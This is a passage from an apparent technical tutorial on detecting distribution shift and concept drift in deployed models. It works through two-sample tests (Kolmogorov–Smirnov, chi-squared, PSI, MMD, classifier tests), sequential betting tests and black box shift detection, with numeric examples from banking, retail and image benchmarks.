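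Hinder and colleagues suggest looking first for any change in the distribution and then testing whether P(Y|X) has changed. They call the first step "unsupervised", but they also use that term for tests on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so an "unsupervised" detector may still need labels. In their experiments with data streams, each change in P(Y|X) coincided with a change in P(X). Their distribution-based detector, ShapeDD, raised an alarm at 66% to 100% of these changes, depending on the dataset, but it also raised 2.1 to 3.6 alarms per stream for changes in P(X) alone.

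### Separating the two changes

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measures the two kinds of change separately. Let Z say whether an example comes from the old data or the recent data. The information that an input and its label together provide about Z has two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first part measures how well one can tell old examples from recent ones by their inputs. The second measures how much the labels improve this. Oda estimates both with two classifiers that predict Z, one from the input alone and the other from the input and its label. If P(Y|X) has not changed, the second part is exactly zero, however much the inputs have changed.

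In the online shop that doesn't record its customers' location, the first classifier could only guess the year, because half of the items were parkas in both years. But customers wanted 26% of the parkas last year and 58% this year. Given equal numbers of examples from the two years, a parka that the customer wanted has a 69% probability of being from this year. The second classifier can use this, and its advantage over the first is the signal of concept drift.

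Only the first signal, which detects input changes, works without labels. The second, which detects real drift, needs correct labels for both the old and the recent data. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 examples, the second signal detected drift exactly 1,000 examples later, and the delay did not affect the first.

Oda tested the method on artificial streams, with ten runs of each type. It raised no false alarms, missed no drift and always identified the type correctly. A detector modeled on D3 missed every change on two types of stream where only the labeling rule, P(Y|X), changed. These results come from a short preprint by a single author, and even with no errors in 40 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%.

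Labels cannot always show whether P(Y|X) has changed. If the old and recent inputs barely overlap, the first classifier can already predict Z almost perfectly, so adding labels can barely improve the prediction. The second signal is then close to zero whether or not P(Y|X) has changed. Oda's monitor reports such data as "incomparable" and recommends collecting more.

### When inputs and labels change together

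The case for the unlabeled methods is strongest where something changes P(X) and P(Y|X) together. Oda examined a benchmark of insect recordings with five documented changes and found that both signals rose at every one. The benchmark's designers had varied the temperature, which affects the signals insects produce in flight. The evidence from computer security is less direct. On four streams of spam, phishing and network attacks, the two versions of MD3 came within about one percentage point of a fully labeled monitor's accuracy on average, using labels for 5% to 19% of the data. But the type of drift in those streams is unknown, and some of the loss in accuracy may have come from covariate shift.

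When the label causes the input, the distribution of inputs and the label that a given input indicates tend to change together. For example, an insect's species determines the signal it produces. If heat changes one species' signals, it normally changes both the overall mix of signals and the species that a given signal indicates. One exception would be two equally common species exchanging signals, which would leave the overall mix unchanged, but this is unlikely.

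This reasoning fails when somebody assigns the label after seeing the input. A platform can ban a topic before anyone writes differently about it, and a reader can lose interest in articles that continue to appear. Price changes, new diagnostic criteria and new laws can also change the labels while the inputs stay the same. An operator with labels from past periods can check how often this happens by computing both of Oda's measures for each period. If the second measure rose while the first stayed near zero, the period contained a drift that none of the unlabeled methods could have caught.

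## Testing whether new inputs differ from old ones

Statisticians have developed many two-sample tests over about a century, and a monitor can use them to compare old inputs with new ones. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 metrics for comparing distributions in medical data alone. These tests differ in which changes in P(X) they detect and how many inputs they need, but none can detect pure concept drift.

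### One feature at a time

The bank's rule only counted payments above 40 euros, so it could not detect amounts spreading out around the same middle value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks every possible cut-off instead. For each amount z, let F_old(z) be the share of source payments that are no larger than z, and F_new(z) the same share among the new payments. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

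D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the source payments are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros, and the new ones are 35, 45, 60, 70 and 80. At 30 euros, F_old is 3/5 and F_new is 0. No other amount gives a larger gap, so D = 0.6. If nothing has changed, all 252 ways of dividing these ten amounts into two groups of five are equally likely, and 90 of them give a gap of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 36%. With samples this small, the p-value falls below 5% only if every payment in one sample is larger than every payment in the other.

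The test can detect smaller gaps when the samples are larger. With 100 payments in each sample, a gap of about 0.19 triggers an alarm at the 5% level, and with 10,000, a gap of about 0.02 does. If the bank's amounts follow a bell curve and become twice as spread out, the largest gap is 0.16. A test comparing a window of 200 payments with a very large source dataset would nearly always detect this change.

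Pearson's chi-squared test does the same job for categories. Suppose 200 old payments consist of 100 made in shops, 80 online and 20 by phone, and 200 new ones consist of 80, 80 and 40. If the shares had not changed, the best estimate from the pooled data would be 90, 80 and 30 in each sample. The statistic adds up the squared deviations from these expected counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

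The chi-squared statistic here is 2 · 10²/90 + 2 · 10²/30 = 8.9. With three categories, chance alone produces a value at least this large 1.2% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a different number, the population stability index (PSI). It also works on categories, so a continuous feature such as income must first be divided into bins. If p is a category's share among the new inputs and q its share in the source data, then

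PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

For the payments above, the index is (0.4 − 0.5) · ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.2 − 0.1) · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.09. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring. In that book's example, a bank need not act if the value is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild its model if it is above 0.25. Monitoring software often uses 0.2 as the upper threshold, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes two distributions with this value as severely different.

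By this rule the payments are stable, although the chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had not changed. The PSI depends only on the shares, not on the number of inputs. With the same shares, it would also be 0.09 for samples of 100 payments, where the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 11%, and for samples of 10,000, where chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

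Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 threshold on a million simulated datasets, each with ten equally common categories, 50 new inputs and no shift. The PSI exceeded 0.25 in 23.6% of them. This happens because, without a shift, the number of new inputs times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of categories minus one. Chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18. With 500 inputs, the average falls to 0.018, and a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would be about 0.03. Minitab incorrectly says that the PSI tends to increase with sample size, when without a shift it tends to decrease.

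Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. With 500 inputs and ten categories, the index exceeded 0.25 in only 0.03% of datasets. A fairly precise measurement of 0.1 should stay below 0.25, so this result is a failure to detect, as they describe it, only if a shift of that size matters to the bank.

Significance tests have the opposite problem when samples are huge. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared US cancer patients from different years, with well over 200,000 patients in each. Most of the chi-squared tests were significant, although the differences were tiny. The researchers recommend the PSI instead and report values as high as 2.96. However, they put percentages into the formula instead of proportions, which multiplied every value by 100. Correctly calculated,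 their largest value is 0.03, so all their comparisons would count as stable under the rule of thumb, including those with the year 2000, where they expected a real change.

Potgieter and colleagues propose building a tolerance into the test. The bank decides in advance how far any category's share may move, say 5 percentage points, and the test raises an alarm only if the chi-squared statistic is too large to be explained by a change within that limit. A larger sample then makes the test more precise without making it more sensitive to changes the bank considers unimportant.

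Bins can also hide a shift. If customers' incomes fall but stay within the same brackets, the PSI does not change. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) therefore advise banks to test the ungrouped values as well, which can give an early sign of a change before it shows up in the bins. They also warn that a stability test cannot distinguish a new kind of customer from a change in measurement, such as when a new lender checks the whole population and adds an enquiry to everyone's credit record.

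### Testing many features at once

A monitor can test each of 20 features separately, but every test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the features are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent.

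This correction reduces the power of each test. With a window of 100 payments, the bank's rule detected a rise from 50% to 70% in the share above 40 euros about 98% of the time. If the amount is one of 20 features, the corrected rule detects a shift only when at least 66 or at most 34 payments are above 40 euros, and its power falls to 84%. With 1,000 features, the upper threshold rises to 71 and the power falls to 46%.

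Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out that the correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. In an extreme case, 20 columns hold the same amount in 20 currencies, so all 20 tests give the same result. The total false-alarm rate is then 0.25% instead of 5%, which needlessly reduces the power to detect shift. They recover some of that power by setting the threshold from comparisons between random parts of the source data.

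Separate tests also miss any change in how features occur together. Suppose half of a bank's card payments use domestic cards and half use foreign ones, and the shops are split evenly too. In the source data, the card and shop are both domestic or both foreign in 90% of payments. Then criminals start using stolen card numbers across the border, and this share falls to 50%. If cards and shops are each still split evenly, a test on either feature alone raises an alarm no more often than before.

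### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, with all their features at once. It requires a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, and the width γ determines how quickly. The squared MMD compares the similarity within the two samples to the similarity between them:

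MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old input is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, so the terms cancel except for random variation. For the Gaussian kernel and similar kernels, the exact MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With enough data, the test can therefore detect any change in P(X), including the one in the card payments.

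For example, with one feature and two payments in each sample, the old payments might be 10 and 20 euros and the new ones 40 and 50. The usual way to choose γ is the median rule, which sets it to the median distance between all pairs of inputs. The six distances here are 10, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 40, so γ = 25. Payments 10 euros apart then have a similarity of 0.85, and payments 40 euros apart have a similarity of 0.08. The average similarity is 0.85 within each sample and 0.27 between them, so MMD² is about 1.2.

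A permutation test checks whether 1.2 is unusually large. It pools the inputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD² for each split. If nothing has changed, the real split into old and new is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, with an MMD² of at least 1.2. The four payments can be split into an old pair and a new pair in six ways. The real split and the one that swaps old and new both give 1.2, and the other four give negative values, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. In practice, the samples are larger and the test uses several hundred random splits.

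The kernel test compares all pairs of inputs, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore ran kernel tests on no more than 1,000 deployment inputs, although they ran other tests on 10,000. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, write that most detectors reprocess the whole source dataset for every new window of inputs, and that using only part of it makes them less accurate.

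### Why power falls with dimension

Kernel tests may become worse at detecting differences as the number of features, d, grows. The error in estimating MMD² does not grow with d, but the true MMD² may shrink, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced part of the common belief that kernel tests cope well with many features to confusion between these two effects.

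The belief also came from simulations in which the problem became easier as features were added. In one well-known experiment, every added feature also shifted, so each one provided more evidence of a difference. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison holds constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and limits how well any test can do. In their main example, the features are independent and normally distributed, and only one of them shifts, by one standard deviation. With the median rule, MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of features. In their simulations, power fell as d grew for every kernel width they tried.

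With d features, the average squared distance is 2d between two old inputs and 2d + 1 between an old and a new input, so the shift adds 1 however many features there are. But squared distances also vary by chance, and their standard deviation grows with the number of features. It is √(8d), which is 2.8 for one feature and 283 for 10,000. The test therefore loses power as features are added. A rough calculation for 100 old and 100 new inputs gives a power of about 90% with 100 features, 30% with 1,000 and 10% with 10,000.

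Separate tests do much better on this shift. Testing each feature's average, with a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features, would detect it about 99% of the time. But if all 10,000 features move by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the MMD test almost always detects the change, while the separate tests detect it only about 12% of the time. A user who doesn't know in advance whether a shift will be concentrated in a few features or spread across many cannot tell which test will work better.

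### Choosing the kernel

The median rule is a convention. Reddi and colleagues found that it worked best among the widths they tried for normal distributions with different means. For Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails, MMD² shrank exponentially with d under the median rule, but only as 1/d with a much larger width. Trying several widths on the same data and reporting the best result would raise the false-alarm rate, so later methods use more careful ways to choose the kernel.

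One approach is to learn the kernel from half of each sample and run the permutation test on the other halves. Learning here means finding the kernel with the highest estimated power, either by tuning γ or by training a neural network that turns each input into a shorter description. The false-alarm rate stays correct because the inputs used in the test played no part in choosing the kernel. A learned kernel can concentrate on the few features that have shifted, which directly addresses the problem with high dimensions, but only half of the data remain for the test.

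Aggregated tests avoid the split by computing MMD² at many widths on all the data. They raise an alarm if any value exceeds its own threshold. The same shuffles determine all the thresholds together, so that the total false-alarm rate is 5%. Because the values at neighboring widths are strongly correlated, this loses less power than a Bonferroni correction would. However, an aggregated test is limited to the kernels on its list. If they all measure plain distance, a shift in one feature out of 10,000 remains hard to detect.

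### Training a classifier to tell new from old

If two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, nobody can tell which set a given input belongs to, except by luck. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test:

1. Label every source input 0 and every deployment input 1, using equal numbers of each. These labels say where an input came from and have nothing to do with Y.
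2. Shuffle the inputs and split them into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a classifier on the training half to predict the 0 or 1.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test half.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50% by a binomial test.

Without a shift, the classifier has a 3.8% chance of getting 113 or more of 200 test inputs right, so a score that high would raise an alarm at the 5% level. The test inputs must be kept out of training because a classifier can memorize its training inputs and get nearly all of them right even without a shift.

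Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for the test's power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the power is about 41% with 200 test inputs and 94% with 1,000. A flexible classifier may be more accurate, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for the test. In their experiments on telling apart conference papers from different fields, a neural network with 20 hidden units had a power of 100% on all five pairs of fields, compared with 88% to 100% for MMD. The two did about equally well on photographs of different facial expressions.

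### The best accuracy any classifier can reach

How far above 50% the accuracy can rise depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the source data and q(x) its probability in deployment. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, a randomly chosen one is old and equal to x with probability p(x)/2, and new and equal to x with probability q(x)/2. The best classifier picks whichever is larger, so

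best accuracy = ½ Σₓ max(p(x), q(x))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, which means that max(p, q) = (p + q)/2 + |p − q|/2. Since p and q each add up to 1,

best accuracy = ½ (1 + ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|) = (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, defined as ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. It equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The remaining share, 1 − TV, is the overlap of the two distributions. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest that banks monitor an overlap statistic because it is easy to interpret.

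In the example of the card payments, there are four possible inputs:

| Card | Shop | Share in source data | Share in deployment | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | home | 45% | 25% | old |
| abroad | abroad | 45% | 25% | old |
| home | abroad | 5% | 25% | new |
| abroad | home | 5% | 25% | new |

Each share changes by 20 percentage points, so TV = ½ · 0.8 = 0.4, and the best attainable accuracy is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70%. Counting directly also gives 70%, since these guesses are right for 90% of the old payments and 50% of the new ones.

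A real classifier may fall short of this limit. A logistic regression with only one weight for the card and one for the shop would learn nothing here, because neither feature has changed on its own. It also needs a term for their combination. Apart from sampling error, the measured accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on TV. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, TV is at least 0.1, but it may be much larger.

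### Variations and their costs

Accuracy is a crude summary because it treats a confident answer and a near-guess alike, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes in its review of classifier tests. The paper adds that these tests are unsuitable for small datasets because they cannot use the full sample for the statistic. An older version of the method trains the classifier on all the data and compares the scores of old and new inputs with an ordinary test for a single feature. Because the classifier was trained on the same inputs it scores, the threshold must come from a permutation test that retrains the classifier after every shuffle.

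The classifier's probabilities contain more information than its yes-or-no answers. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the fact that the odds of an input being new equal q(x)/p(x) times a constant set by the sample sizes. A test on these odds approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

Unequal sample sizes also make accuracy misleading. With 10,000 old inputs and 500 new ones, a classifier that labels every input "old" is right 95% of the time without detecting any difference. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests moving the cut-off from 50% to the share of new inputs in the data, here about 5%. The classifier would then label an input "new" whenever its estimated probability of being new exceeds that share, and the test would give equal weight to the error rates on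 old and new inputs.

Many users avoid the cut-off by reporting the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new input a higher score than a random old one. It is 50% if there is no shift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier to distinguish an Australian hospital's emergency patients of 2018–2023 from those of 2016–2017, and got an AUROC of 70%. They also computed the PSI of each feature, which helped to locate the change. The recorded complaint had a PSI above 0.25 in all but one quarter, while the PSI for age stayed below 0.02, although patients were on average 1.7 years older by the end.

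### Which inputs look newest

A classifier also scores every input. Rabanser and colleagues rank the deployment inputs by the classifier's confidence that they are new and show the user the top of the list. In the card example, payments with a home card in a foreign shop would be near the top. An analyst who saw twenty of them in a row might suspect stolen card numbers, but would not from a p-value alone. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that users can also inspect which features the classifier relies on most.

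Such a list exists even when nothing has changed, because some inputs always have the highest scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use it only after the binomial test has found a significant difference. A high score also doesn't prove that a particular input is unusual. In the card example, a cross-border payment has a 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 83% probability of being new, but the source data also contained such payments.

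Testing with a classifier takes more computation. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt note that the user must retrain the classifier for every new window, whereas a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no training.

### Testing every day

A monitor that repeats its test on each new window will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the data never change. If a daily test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the days are independent, the chance of getting through 30 days without a false alarm is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%. Over 90 days it is about 1%.

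Adding each day's inputs to one growing sample and retesting the total still causes too many false alarms. A standard test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of about 14% if the user checks the result five times as the data come in, and about 25% with twenty checks. The rate approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

A bank that accepts one false alarm a year can run its daily test at a level of 1/365, or 0.27%. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm within 5%, it could divide the 5% among all future days, for instance by testing at a level of 5%/(t(t + 1)) on day t. These levels add up to 5%, but they soon become very strict. From day 162 on, a window of 20 payments could not raise an alarm even if all 20 exceeded 40 euros.

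Sequential tests based on betting keep the same guarantee with a smaller drawback. Suppose again that exactly half of the bank's payments normally exceed 40 euros. The bank starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on every payment, multiplying the stake by 1.4 if the payment exceeds 40 euros and by 0.6 otherwise. As long as nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality implies that in a fair game, a stake that can never become negative has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial size. If the bank raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs the monitor and however often it checks.

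If 70% of payments are above 40 euros from the start, the stake grows by about 8.6% per payment in the long run and reaches 20 after roughly 40 payments. But these factors suit a share of 70%. If the share were 60%, the stake would slowly shrink and the bank would probably never notice the change. To guard against this, the bank can split its stake among several bets with different factors, since a mixture of fair games is also fair.

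A shift that begins late is a more serious problem. While nothing changes, the stake typically shrinks by about 8% per payment, so after ten days of 20 payments each, hardly anything is left to bet with. To avoid this, the bank can hold most of the money back and start a new bet every day, using 1/(t(t + 1)) of the original stake on day t. It then needs about 45 payments to detect a shift that begins on the first day, and about 180 payments, or nine days, to detect one that begins after a year. The daily tests with shrinking levels could no longer detect such a late shift at all.

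The same idea works with a classifier, which suits inputs with many features. For each bet, the monitor tosses a coin to decide whether to give the classifier the newest deployment input or an unused source input. The classifier guesses which one it received, and the monitor multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the guess is right and by 0.6 if it is wrong. Without a shift, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever classifier the monitor uses, so the game is fair. The monitor can also retrain the classifier on earlier inputs between bets. In the card payments example, the best possible classifier is right 70% of the time and would need roughly 40 guesses to detect the shift. But the monitor can use each source input only once, so it needs a large supply to run for years.

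## Detectors that read the monitored model's own outputs and features

A photograph consists of thousands or millions of pixel values, and a test on all of them can easily miss a shift that affects only a few. The monitored model already reduces each photograph to a much shorter description. A classifier with ten classes, for example, computes a list of internal features and uses them to produce ten scores that add up to 1. A detector can test the scores or the features instead of the pixels. Any such shorter description is called a representation.

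### Black box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues proposed running the test on the model's outputs and named the method black box shift detection, because it requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on source inputs that played no part in its training, and store the outputs.
2. Run the model on a window of deployment inputs.
3. Compare the two sets of outputs with a two-sample test.
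4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the chosen level.

Training inputs would be unsuitable for the first step. Models are usually more confident on inputs they were trained on, so any new data would look shifted.

The "hard" version of the method compares how often the model predicts each class, using a chi-squared test. The "soft" version compares the scores themselves, with one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class and a Bonferroni correction. The soft version can detect shifts that change the scores but not the predicted classes. Suppose a new scanner produces blurrier X-rays, and the typical pneumonia score of an ill patient drops from 95% to 70%. The model still predicts pneumonia for the same patients, so only the soft version would detect the change.

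Lipton and colleagues designed the method for label shift, in which class frequencies change. Such a change must alter the model's outputs if the model distinguishes the classes. They tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from one of two samples. With half of the fives removed, a test on the outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images and nearly as much as a test on the true labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

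The method's power depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose one of two equally common classes rises from 50% to 60% of inputs. If the model is right 90% of the time on both classes, it now predicts that class for 0.6 · 90% + 0.4 · 10% = 58% of inputs, up from 50%. If it is right only 55% of the time, that share rises only to 51%, and a test needs about 64 times as many inputs to detect the change. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt confirmed this on 21 tabular datasets by replacing some of a model's predictions with random labels. The more predictions they replaced, the fewer shifts the test detected.

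### Which representation detects most

Rabanser and colleagues compared black box shift detection with the main alternatives on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They simulated ten kinds of shift. Three added noise of different strengths, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images to different degrees. One made tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier, and one removed images of a single class. The other two combined altered images with a change in class frequencies. They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100%, repeated each test on five random splits of the data, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

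For some of the methods, the table gives the share of shifts each one detected, by number of deployment images. An autoencoder is a network meant to compress an image and reconstruct it. The untrained one here used random weights to convert each image into 32 numbers.

| Representation | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | one per class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
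| Raw pixels | one per pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | one per number | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder | kernel test | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Class scores | kernel test | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Predicted class | chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell new from old | binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing each class score separately worked best overall, but with a kernel test the class scores did worse than the untrained autoencoder. The classifier trained to tell new images from old was nearly useless on very small samples, partly because it uses half the images for training. Even with 50 images, its detection rate was only 11%.

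These averages depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate. Using class scores and at least 20 images, they always detected a shift to altered images of zeros only. They detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, although black box shift detection was designed for this kind of change. They detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. But the shift was often small, since removing a tenth of the images of one class reduces its share only from 10% to about 9%.

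Two of the detected shifts were harmless. One was in COIL-100, a dataset of 100 objects, each photographed from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used the views from 0° to 175° as source data and those from 180° to 355° as deployment data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old ones. When they mixed all the angles at random, the tests correctly found no shift.

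The other case, which surprised the researchers, was MNIST. Its training and test sets are supposed to be random samples of the same digits, yet the tests detected a shift between them. Many of the images that looked most like new data showed a six. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centered. A separate test on the pixels of the sixes confirmed the difference, with a p-value of 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 · 10⁻⁵. The difference is still too small to matter to a digit classifier.

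To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the deployment inputs that look least like the training data and measuring the model's accuracy on them. They report that this requires labeling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred inputs. However, the model may do worse on these inputs than on the rest of the window because they are the most unusual.

### Later results

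Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reported the AUROC, here the chance that a shifted window of images scores higher than an unshifted one. With ResNet50, a widely used network, separate tests on the class scores reached 61% for windows of 10 images, 87% for 50 and nearly 100% for 1,000. Separate tests on the network's internal features reached 72% for 10 images but only 86% for 1,000. The features contain more information than the class scores computed from them, but a given test may use it less effectively.

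Bar-Shalom and colleagues also developed a detector that uses only the model's confidence. It sets a series of confidence thresholds on the source data, so that about 90% of source images exceed the lowest, 80% the next, and so on. It raises an alarm if too few images in a new window exceed these thresholds. With windows of 50 images, it scored above 90% on all three networks in the study. It is fast because it needs only the stored thresholds. With a million source images, a decision took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for the tests on class scores. But it responds only to a fall in confidence, so a shift that makes the model more confident will not trigger it.

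The ranking was different on tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that, with 1,000 inputs, tests on the class scores were correct in 54% of cases, compared with 69% for separate tests on the raw features. A likely reason is that their datasets had at most a few hundred columns, and a column such as income or age means something on its own, unlike a single pixel.

### A shift that leaves the outputs unchanged

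A representation is shorter than the input, so many different inputs usually have the same one. Lipton and colleagues note what this implies for any fixed model f:

same P(X, Y) ⇒ same P(X) ⇒ same distribution of f(X)

Neither implication holds in reverse. P(X, Y) can change while P(X) stays the same, which is pure concept drift. P(X) can also change while the distribution of outputs stays the same, if only the mix of inputs behind each output changes. A test on the raw inputs can detect this second kind of change, but a test on the outputs can't.

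Suppose an online shop uses a model to predict from reviews whether customers liked a product. Feature a is 1 if the review's words are positive and 0 if they are negative. Feature b is 1 if the writer tagged the review as sarcastic and 0 otherwise. The correct label is a for untagged reviews and the opposite of a for tagged ones. The model uses only the words, so its output is always a.

In the source data, half of the reviews have positive words and 5% carry the tag, regardless of their words. The model is wrong only about the tagged reviews, so its accuracy is 95%. Then sarcasm becomes more common, and 50% of reviews carry the tag. Half of the reviews still have positive words, so the model still predicts "liked" for half of them. If its confidence was 95% on every review before, it still is, but its accuracy has fallen to 50%.

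A test on the outputs detects this change no more often than it raises false alarms, however many reviews it compares. A test on b can detect it from just 20 reviews, among which the shop should expect one tag before the change and ten after it. An alarm set at four or more tags would go off falsely in 1.6% of such windows and detect the change 99.9% of the time.

This is a covariate shift in the raw inputs, because the chance that a customer liked the product, given the words and the tag, never changed. But for a detector that receives only a, it is pure concept drift. Reviews with positive words are as common as before, but the share of them written by satisfied customers has fallen from 95% to 50%. In general, for a representation r, P(Y|r) can change even if every P(Y|x) stays the same, because the mix of inputs that map to r can change. The shop selling parkas had the same problem because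 it never recorded its customers' location. In this example the tag is recorded, but the representation discards it.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can leave a representation unchanged, but speculate that this may be "exceedingly unlikely" unless somebody causes it on purpose. It probably is unlikely, but a test can also miss a shift that leaves the representation almost unchanged. If the share of positive words had risen from 50% to 51% while the tags spread, a test on the outputs would need about 20,000 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would also be detecting the one-point change in wording, although the tags cause the damage.

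### When a model can safely ignore a feature

Accuracy depends on the labels as well as the predictions, so one cannot defend black box shift detection just by pointing out that whatever the model ignores cannot change its predictions. The sarcasm tag determined whether each prediction was right without changing any of them.

The defense works if all inputs with the same representation r also have the same P(Y|x), so that the discarded details add no information about the label. Statisticians call such a representation sufficient. In the review example, the words alone are not sufficient. When a representation is sufficient, a covariate shift can change the mix of inputs behind each value of r, but it cannot change P(Y|r). If the distribution of r also stays the same, so does the accuracy of any model whose predictions depend only on r.

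An operator can partly check this condition before deployment by training a second model on the full inputs. If the second model predicts the source labels better than the best model that uses only the representation, the representation has discarded something useful. A model with access to the tag would reach 100% instead of 95%. But this check can detect only the loss of details that vary in the source data. If no source review had been sarcastic, the tag would not have improved the second model's predictions.

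Where the condition holds, ignoring details is an advantage, because a monitor should not raise an alarm every time the background of a photograph changes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that developers design networks to give the same prediction when, for example, an object moves within the picture. Using those predictions to detect covariate shift works against that design, because a model's outputs reveal less about such changes as the model becomes more robust to them.

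### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

The discarded details can be especially important when a new kind of input arrives. Some methods use the model's confidence, or the distance between an input's features and those of the training data, to decide whether that single input comes from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues argue that neither approach answers that question. Training a network to distinguish cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from an airplane. If an airplane happens to have some of the features that separate cats from dogs, the network may confidently classify it as a cat.

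In one study, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and a distance-based detector gave a random dog a higher score than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time. Confidence-based detectors were no more reliable in the study's ImageNet tests. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

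A batch of inputs can reveal a difference that is too small to notice in any one of them. If the distance scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average dog scores 0.13 standard deviations higher than the average familiar image. A test on about 450 dogs would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if only a tenth of the new images are dogs, the test would need about 45,000 images. Black box shift detection may do better, because a network that labels dogs as cats will predict "cat" too often. But this method provides much less evidence of a shift if the dogs replace the cats, as they might at an animal shelter that switches from cats to dogs, because the share of "cat" predictions could stay the same while all of them became wrong.

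A missed difference isn't necessarily a failure, though, if the model still answers correctly. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector based on the model's confidence accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly.

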